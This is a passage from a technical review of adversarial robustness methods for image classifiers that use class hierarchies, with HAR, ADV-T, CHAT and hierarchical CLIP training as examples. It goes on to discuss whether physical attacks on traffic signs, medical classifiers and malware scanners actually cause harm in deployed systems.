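The product rule can choose a label from the wrong group even when the coarse network favors the right one. Suppose the coarse network gives a picture of a Persian cat 0.6 for "cats" and 0.4 for "vehicles". The cat network gives 0.5 to "Persian cat", 0.3 to "Siamese cat" and 0.2 to "tabby cat", while the vehicle network gives 0.9 to "sedan". "Persian cat" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "sedan" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the label is "sedan". An attacker can exploit this by lowering the cat network's highest probability and raising the vehicle network's. The vehicle network was trained only on vehicles, so nothing in its training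 discourages a confident prediction for a picture of a cat.

The next table shows superclass accuracy for a single network and for HAR, with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Untargeted: single | Untargeted: HAR | Superclass attack: single | Superclass attack: HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.4% | 86.4% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 88.2% | 86.1% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
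| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 70.7% | 63.3% | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 69.6% | 66.4% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 37.0% | 29.9% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 41.3% | 32.4% | 28.8% | 28.9% |

In every row, HAR does better than the single network under the superclass attack and worse under the untargeted one. But on the full CIFAR-100, its advantage under the superclass attack is small enough to be chance. Ma's team ran that attack on 1,000 pictures, so 24.4% against 24.0% is a difference of four pictures, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With an L2 budget of 0.5, HAR's lead was 1.1 points, which could also be chance.

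The drawback of HAR is much lower accuracy on untouched CIFAR-100 pictures. It gave the exact label for 48.5% of them, compared with 58.6% for the single network, and the right superclass for 66.2%, compared with 69.8%. This may be partly because each fine network learns from only 2,500 pictures, a twentieth of the training set.

HAR's 7.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 is too large to be chance, but its architecture may not explain most of it. The single network in that comparison was a ResNet34, while HAR consists of smaller ResNet10s. In another experiment, Ma's team trained a single ResNet10 on the same data, and it scored 77.4% under the superclass attack, only about 2 points behind HAR. A single network trained with TRADES also did as well as HAR trained with plain adversarial training.

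The gain of 10 or 11 points on the 25-class dataset is the best evidence for HAR. The dataset's five superclasses have little in common, which probably makes them easier for the coarse network to distinguish. There is no result for a single ResNet10 on these classes, so the choice of baseline could have inflated this gain too.

HAR's scores may also be slightly too high. Ma's team tried a second superclass attack that uses only the coarse network. On the adversarially trained HAR, this attack was weaker than the one on the whole system, leaving 30.0% of pictures in the right superclass. On a HAR without adversarial training, it was stronger, leaving 0% compared with 3.3% for the attack on the whole system. Since neither attack is always stronger, an evaluator should count a picture as safe only if it stays in the right superclass under both. Ma and colleagues report the two results separately,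 and a combined score could easily erase a lead of four pictures.

HAR might improve if the coarse network chose the superclass and the fine network chose only within it. A high-confidence prediction from the vehicle network could then no longer override a correct one from the coarse network. The bibliography dblp lists only the 2021 preprint on HAR by Ma and colleagues, so they do not appear to have published this kind of follow-up.

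### Training on targets outside the superclass

A simpler method, ADV-T, keeps a single network and changes the attacks used to train it. Each attack pushes a training picture towards a label picked at random from outside the picture's superclass.

The resulting network, ADV-T, beat ordinary adversarial training by about 4 points of superclass accuracy under untargeted PGD but fell 3 points behind it under the full superclass attack. That deficit could be chance, but ADV-T trailed again with an L2 budget, scoring 38.5% against 42.9%.

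The untargeted result is misleading because ADV-T does nothing to strengthen the borders between classes in the same superclass. An untargeted attack on a picture of a maple therefore tends to get it labelled an oak and go no further. Under the untargeted attack, 24% of all pictures received a wrong label inside the right superclass with ADV-T, compared with 16% after ordinary adversarial training. The weak borders divert untargeted attacks towards these milder mistakes, but they don't protect against an attacker who targets a class in another superclass.

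The training attacks were probably also too easy to resist. A random target is often out of the attacker's reach within the budget, whereas a real attacker can pick the easiest of the 95. ADV-T labelled 64.7% of untouched pictures correctly, six points more than ordinary adversarial training, which fits this explanation because weaker training attacks usually reduce accuracy less. Trying all 95 targets for every training picture would take far too long, but the single-run losses that Kumano and colleagues published a year later would be a practical substitute.

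### Adding the superclass to the loss

Ma's team also tried adversarial training with a hierarchical loss, which adds a second cross-entropy term for the superclass:

$$L = -\log p_y - \log \sum_{i\in S(y)} p_i.$$

If the network gives a picture of a Persian cat a probability of 0.5 for "Persian cat" and 0.9 for the three cat labels together, the first term is 0.69 and the second is 0.11. Moving probability from "sedan" to "Siamese cat" lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so training encourages the network to put its remaining probability on other labels in the correct category.

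The team trained two ResNet10s on CIFAR-10, one with each loss. The table shows their superclass accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Untargeted attack using the ordinary loss | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Untargeted attack using the hierarchical loss | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Superclass attack | 77.4% | 22.3% |

The network with the hierarchical loss scores three or four points better than the one with the ordinary loss in the first three tests, but 55 points worse in the last. The third test is especially misleading. On the network with the ordinary loss, its result is within a point of the full superclass attack's, so an evaluator might consider it an adequate shortcut. But the network with the hierarchical loss was trained against the attack used in the third test, and on that network the two results differ by 59 points.

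The fine labels contain a warning that something was wrong. Under the untargeted attack with the ordinary loss, the network with the hierarchical loss still gave the exact label for 38.3% of pictures. Every picture that keeps its exact label under all possible attacks must also keep its superclass under all possible attacks, so

$$\text{true superclass accuracy} \ge \text{true robust accuracy}.$$

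The superclass attack showed that superclass accuracy is at most 22.3%. True robust accuracy can be no higher than that, so the untargeted test overstated it by at least 16 points. Anyone who runs both kinds of attack can make this check without running anything else.

Ma and colleagues do not explain the collapse. One possible cause is gradient masking. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that masking makes a network's gradients uninformative to an attacker but leaves the network open to attacks prepared on another network.

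Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, so Ma's team concludes that evaluators should compare models by the lowest limit found so far. Under that rule, HAR is at least as good as a single network, and both ADV-T and the hierarchical loss are worse than ordinary adversarial training. The untargeted scores reverse all three comparisons.

### Learning the taxonomy from the top down

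Jeanneret and colleagues teach a network the taxonomy of 1,010 species by training it in stages. Their Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT) first trains the network to tell a few very broad groups apart, then moves down the evolutionary tree one level at a time.

1. Train the network on attacked pictures, with the categories at the current height as labels.
2. Replace the last layer with a larger one that has a list of weights for each category one level down.
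3. Give every new category a copy of its parent's weights, so that each bird order starts out as "bird".
4. Train again with the new labels.

The last change of labels comes after 35% of the training steps, so the model spends the remaining 65% learning the species themselves. Spacing the stages evenly instead lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 34.1% to 26.4%.

Copying the weights contributes little. With the same settings, a network trained without the curriculum labelled 11.1% of pictures correctly under 50 steps of PGD. The curriculum raised this to 11.9% with fresh random weights at each stage and 12.2% with copied weights. The average mistake fell from 3.25 steps in the tree without the curriculum to 3.05 with fresh weights and 3.01 with copied weights.

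According to the abstract, CHAT raises robust accuracy by 1.85 percentage points overall and reduces the average mistake by 0.17 steps. The gains against the team's three hierarchical attacks, 1.45, 1.72 and 1.91 points, suggest a slightly smaller improvement in accuracy. These are modest improvements on low scores, but CHAT, unlike HAR, also raises accuracy on untouched pictures. It also helped when the team replaced the underlying adversarial training with TRADES.

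The milder average is misleading because it includes errors the network makes even without an attack. Subtracting those errors gives the average distance of the mistakes that the attack causes. NHA@3, the attack in the last two rows, is designed to change the predicted species' taxonomic order.

| Budget and attack | Average mistake, without CHAT | Average mistake, with CHAT | Caused by the attack, without CHAT | Caused by the attack, with CHAT |
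|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, PGD | 3.20 | 3.06 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 8/255, PGD | 3.71 | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.49 |
| 4/255, NHA@3 | 3.41 | 3.27 | 4.32 | 4.28 |
| 8/255, NHA@3 | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Rounding in the published figures could account for the differences between the last two columns. CHAT makes a network's everyday mistakes milder and slightly reduces the number of pictures that get a wrong label under attack. But when an attack succeeds on a picture the network had labelled correctly, the new label is as far from the correct one as it would be without CHAT.

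CHAT still lowered the average severity of mistakes under hierarchical AutoAttack, which also targets pictures whose species the model had already got wrong. Severity fell from 4.32 to 4.21 at 4/255 and from 4.92 to 4.76 at 8/255.

### Training on attacks between similar classes

Abreu and colleagues did the opposite of ADV-T and pushed each CIFAR-100 training picture towards one of the five labels nearest to the true one in WordNet. At first they kept the true label, so a picture of a wolf pushed towards "fox" was still labelled "wolf". This did not make the network's mistakes milder than an ordinary network's, perhaps because it taught the network to resist the least harmful mistakes.

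They then changed the label of the altered picture to half "wolf" and half "fox", which rewards the network for treating the two as related. This helped slightly. In the best version, the network then trained for 100 more rounds on untouched pictures with their normal labels. Under heavy alterations, with an L2 size of 1.5 to 2, this network made milder mistakes than either an ordinary or an adversarially trained one.

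Changes of that size can be visible. In one example, a faint wheel appeared on a ship after the image was altered, and the model labelled it a car. The team treats such pictures partly as a stand-in for bad conditions in general, and it also tested 19 kinds of natural damage, such as blur and altered contrast. At the highest level of damage, the staged network made milder mistakes than the ordinary network for 15 of the 19 kinds, but at the lowest level, the ordinary network more often made the milder mistakes.

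This is useful evidence about a home robot working in poor light, but much weaker evidence about attackers, because the team used only untargeted attacks and measured severity only among the mistakes. The final stage of training includes no attacks, so the network may well have lost most of its resistance to an attack on the superclass.

Newer research on fairness, which here means making a model about equally robust on every class, also takes relations between classes into account. *DAFA*, a method reviewed in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), shifts robustness between similar classes by giving each class its own weight and attack strength. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training neglects classes such as "cat", which lie close to several others.

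This kind of fairness can help if the neglected class is "pedestrian", but it is not designed to make mistakes milder and could make them worse. Balance Adversarial Training, another method in the review, also tries to even out how easily attacks produce each wrong label. If attacked images of cats were labeled as dogs less often and as trucks more often, the errors would be more evenly spread but more severe.

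### Attacks on several levels at once

The most recent defence that uses a taxonomy is for CLIP. Dong and colleagues train it on a single change δ to each picture that raises the loss at several levels of the hierarchy together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{l=0}^{5}\Big(1-\frac{l}{6}\Big)\,L_l(x+\delta).$$

Level 0 is the fine class, with a weight of 1, and level 5 is the broadest category, with a weight of 1/6. The attack uses one change for all levels, so for a wolf it has to disturb "wolf", "canine" and "mammal" at once. Each round of training takes 73 minutes this way, compared with 70 for fine classes alone and 154 for a separate change at each level.

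The method also places labels and pictures in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow without limit towards the edge. Broad categories sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is room to keep them apart. No picture is labelled with a broad category such as "canine", so the method averages the positions of wolves and dogs to get a position for it.

The table gives averages over 15 datasets under AutoAttack. TeCoA is an earlier way of adversarially training CLIP on fine classes only.

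| Training | Fine, untouched | Fine, attacked | Superclass, untouched | Superclass, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Several levels, ordinary space | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
| Several levels, hyperbolic space | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

Including superclasses in the training accounts for about 8 of the 10 points gained on attacked superclasses. The hyperbolic space contributes most of the gain on fine classes. Much of the improvement is in ordinary accuracy, since scores on unattacked pictures rose by about as much as scores on attacked ones. Among the pictures that CLIP put in the right superclass, the attack moved 24% to a wrong one with TeCoA and 20% with the new method.

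This is a bigger gain than HAR achieved on CIFAR-100, but the tests differ. Dong's team had CLIP choose directly between superclass names, whereas Ma's team checked which superclass the predicted fine label belonged to. Dong's team also limited attacks to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR images. With training and attacks at 4/255, the new method's accuracy on fine classes was 14.7%, less than two points above TeCoA's. AoS, a stronger competing method from 2025, came within about half a point of the new method on fine classes at 1/255, but the superclass comparison omits it.

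The taxonomy does not have to be perfect. For datasets without one, Dong and colleagues asked a language model to propose superclasses and checked them by hand. When they deliberately put 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the wrong superclass, fine-class accuracy under attack fell only from 44.6% to 43.1%. They did not report how the wrong groupings affected superclass accuracy, which probably fell more.

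## Whether the label decides the harm in a working system

A wrong label does harm only if a system acts on it, and tests show that driving systems often don't. In one simulation, an attack hid a stop sign from the car's detector about 71% of the time, but the car still stopped in every run. How early the error starts and how long it lasts often matter more than which wrong label it is. Speed limit signs are the clearest exception, because some cars set their speed from the number they read.

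### Judging an attack by what the system does

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should look for mistakes that make the whole system break a stated requirement. Their example is an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to spot obstacles. The car must always stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle:

$$\|x_{\text{car}}(t) - x_{\text{obstacle}}(t)\|_2 \ge 2 \quad\text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T.$$

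Nobody can check every possible camera picture, so they narrow the search.

1. Assume that the network labels every picture correctly, and find the situations in which the car keeps its distance.
2. Assume that the network labels every picture wrongly, and find the situations in which the car still keeps its distance.
3. Look for mistakes only in situations that are in the first set but not the second, and check whether each mistake leads to a violation.

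In all other situations, the car is either safe or unsafe regardless of which labels the network gets wrong.

One of the mistakes involved a vehicle too far away to be a hazard. Another, which could have led to a violation, involved a nearby vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road. A cost matrix would score the two mistakes equally if the labels were the same, because it has no entry for distance.

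In a second experiment, the team retrained a network that detects cows on the road, using pictures it had previously got wrong. In simulation, the car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed, because the network recognised it earlier and the car braked sooner.

Dreossi and colleagues also recommend using the network's confidence, but their evidence is weak. They trained the cow network specifically to avoid confident mistakes. The best version was right on 89% of the pictures that had fooled the original network, but on only 50% of ordinary test pictures, which is no better than chance.

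*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a definition under which an input is adversarial if it makes the system violate its specification. This fits the argument about harm, but it means the same altered sign can be adversarial for one car and not for another.

### A stop sign labelled as a speed limit

The best-known attack on a road sign measured only labels. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, arranged to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign to make a network label it "speed limit 45". The network did so in photographs from all 15 positions tested and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign. A similar attack on a second network produced "speed limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

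No vehicle acted on these labels, and the team cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less careful cropping, the success rates fell to about 70% and 60%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised the related objection that a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, which is a different task from labelling a cropped picture. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

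The 15 positions were also only 5 to 40 feet from the sign. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 49 feet (15 metres) to brake, so it couldn't stop in time from any of them. The drive-by videos are better evidence because they began about 250 feet away, though the car never exceeded 20 mph.

Ignoring low-confidence labels might not have made the car stop. From 4 of the 15 positions, the first network gave "speed limit 45" a probability below 0.5, so a cautious system could have ignored that label. But it would then have had no stop sign label to act on.

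### Tracking and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested existing attacks that hide a stop sign, so that the detector reports nothing there. They measured outdoors how often detectors missed the printed signs at each distance, then randomly removed detections at those rates in a simulation of a full driving system. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

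The car still stopped because its software tracks objects across frames. Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object only after it has been missing for 6 frames in a row, and a research tracker in the same study does so after 40. If an attack hides the sign in 70% of frames at random, the chance of hiding it throughout a given run of 6 frames is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. For a run of 40 frames, the chance is less than one in a million. The attacker also has to break the tracking before the car comes within braking distance of the sign. Real misses may come in longer runs than random ones, which would make the tracking easier to break.

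The team then designed attacks with the braking distance in mind. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has a size in the picture of $s = Lf/D$, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size *s* is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{Lf}{s^2}.$$

The sign is therefore small in most frames, but earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. The new attacks use the realistic sizes and leave out distances too short for the car to stop. The table shows results for RP2, the method Eykholt's team devised, and for another attack, FTE. The "critical range" is the part of the approach where hiding the sign can still affect whether the car stops.

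| Attack | Speed | Sign hidden, whole approach | Sign hidden, critical range | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, original | 25 mph | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2, realistic sizes only | 25 mph | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| RP2, both changes | 25 mph | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE, original | 35 mph | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, both changes | 35 mph | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

From the first row to the second, the ordinary success rate rises by only 3 percentage points, but the car goes from always stopping to failing to stop at the line in nine runs out of ten. The detector makes the same mistake in every row, missing a stop sign, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a taxonomy or a cost matrix.

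Existing attacks did sometimes cause collisions. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with an existing hiding pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 0% to 20% of runs at 25 mph, depending on the detector, and in 60% to 100% at 35 mph.

Later simulations also suggest that timing matters. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs were harder to detect, so the car braked late and passed the sign. *AdROD* (2026) tests two versions of a defence that recovers a hidden stop sign. One version waits until the tracked sign has been missing for several frames. At high speed, this delay leaves less distance for braking, so even the correct label can arrive too late to be of much use.

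### Production cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute network it tried, only two worked, both on the stop sign and the same car. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring them to other networks.

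One likely reason is that three of the four cars stored signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it stored a minute after the team hid it, and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each with probability *x*. Then

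$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time, although the ordinary success rate is 50% for both.

The team did not test relabelling, where the car reads one sign as another, but points out that the result would depend on whether a later label replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps only the first label, or only the last, the attacker has to succeed only in that one period, and the probability of this is *x*, or 50% in the example. Relabelling a speed limit would then be easier than hiding it but harder than making a false one appear. With a stop sign, the display might alternate between the right sign and the wrong one.

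Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is worse. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) consider relabelling more dangerous because the attacker can choose what the car does. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that relabelling a sign has less direct consequences than hiding one or making one appear. For a stop sign, the difference may be small. A car will fail to stop whether it reads the sign as "speed limit 45" or doesn't see it at all, though the misreading may also make it speed up.

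In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that cars read as signs, though only 21% of the people surveyed saw a real sign in them. Two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of drives. In a separate simulation, the team's false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older posters never did. The team attributes this mainly to the car recognising the older posters only when it was too close to react. A car's memory therefore helps an attacker only if the car reads the false sign early enough.

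Even frequent false detections may not change what a car does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians carrying patterns that a car's detector mistakes for a stop sign. Several patterns produced many false detections without making the car stop, and the cause is still unknown.

An ordinary cost matrix has a row for each true class, so it doesn't cover false signs, where no real sign exists. An evaluator would have to add a row for "no sign". The matrix would then show that a false stop sign on a motorway is harmful, but not whether the car would recognise it in time to brake.

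Both tests on production cars recorded what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car braked. Wang and Xie's team also drove at only 5 mph.

### When the car follows the number

A test by technicians at the security company McAfee shows that a wrong label can directly affect what a car does. Fortune (2020) reported that they put a piece of tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to accelerate. According to Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers*, the car's Speed Assist feature used the camera's reading to set the cruise-control speed.

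Here the label itself caused the danger. Like other mix-ups between speed limits, the mistake would have counted as mild under a taxonomy but could have counted as serious under a cost matrix.

The test was a demonstration, and the driver slowed the car safely. Digital Trends reported that Intel, which owned the maker of the camera system, disputed that this was an adversarial attack, arguing that the tape might have fooled some people too. Newer Teslas used different cameras and were not affected.

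Zimmer's team studied the same kind of mistake by shining patterns of infrared light that people can't see onto road signs. They grouped the wrong labels by the action they would probably cause. The figures below are the best success rates in digital tests.

| Mistake | Expected action | German signs | American signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Brake | 96.1% | 100% |
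| Speed limit read as the highest limit | Accelerate | 99.9% | 100% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | Drive on | 76.4% | 98.5% |

The stop sign was the hardest to relabel, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute to how different it looks from a speed limit sign. But misreading a low speed limit as the highest one could also kill someone, and that was among the easiest mistakes to cause. No car responded to the labels in these tests, so how a car would act on them is assumed.

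Different wrong labels for the same sign can also lead a car to take opposite actions. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a rotating infrared display in front of a stop sign led networks to label the sign "no vehicles", "keep right" or "speed limit 30". A car would presumably not drive on if it obeyed "no vehicles", but might go straight through the junction if it obeyed "speed limit 30".

All this evidence comes from simulations, laboratory tests and staged drives. None of it documents an attacker causing a crash on a public road by altering a sign.

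### Harm without a wrong label

An attacker can also cause a dangerous action without changing any label. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to disturb stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. On one commercial camera, they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system.

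*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites another attack, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Even a perfect method of scoring wrong labels would miss both attacks, because the errors are in distance and steering.

### Medical images

Dreossi and colleagues mention health care and malware detection as fields that need trustworthy classifiers, but their experiments cover only driving. In their skin-lesion test, Xin's team counted how many malignant lesions the classifier detected, but not how many patients a doctor would have treated.

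The label may not decide the harm if a clinic acts on the classifier's confidence. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose lesion the classifier gives at least a 10% probability of being malignant. An attacker who lowers the probability from 60% to 30% changes the label from "malignant" to "benign", but the clinic still refers the patient. An attacker who lowers it from 15% to 5% leaves the label at "benign", but the patient loses the referral. A cost matrix based on labels would wrongly count the first attack as harmful and the second as harmless. A matrix based on the decision to refer would get both right. A taxonomy of diseases would not help, since the decision depends on the probability.

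If a doctor examines every lesion, a false "benign" from the software may do little harm, because the doctor can still catch the cancer. If the doctor sees only the lesions that the software flags, the doctor can correct a false alarm but won't see a cancer that the software labeled benign.

Billing rules could create a different motive. If an insurer covered the removal of a lesion only when the software labelled it malignant, a dishonest clinic would want to cause false alarms. The insurer would lose money, and some patients would have surgery they didn't need. A cost matrix that counted only missed cancers would give this attack a score of zero.

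### Malware

In malware detection, the label can directly determine what the system does. If a scanner blocks every file labelled "malicious" and lets every other file run, an attacker only needs the malware to be labelled "benign". A cost matrix can weight this error more heavily than the reverse, which is impossible with a taxonomy's symmetric distances.

Some scanners also name the type of malware. Mistaking a worm for ransomware makes little difference if the scanner blocks both, so a good test would be a superclass attack that succeeds only if it changes the label from "malicious" to "benign".

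The harm also depends on the scanner's confidence and timing. A company may block only files that score above 90% for "malicious", to avoid stopping legitimate programs. An attacker then only has to lower the score to 89%, where "malicious" is still by far the likelier label. If the scanner correctly labels ransomware an hour after it starts running, the files may already be encrypted.

The harm from a false alarm depends on which program the scanner blocks. Blocking a hospital's patient-record system could do more damage than letting through a program that only shows unwanted advertisements, so even in this simple case, two labels may be too few to determine the harm.
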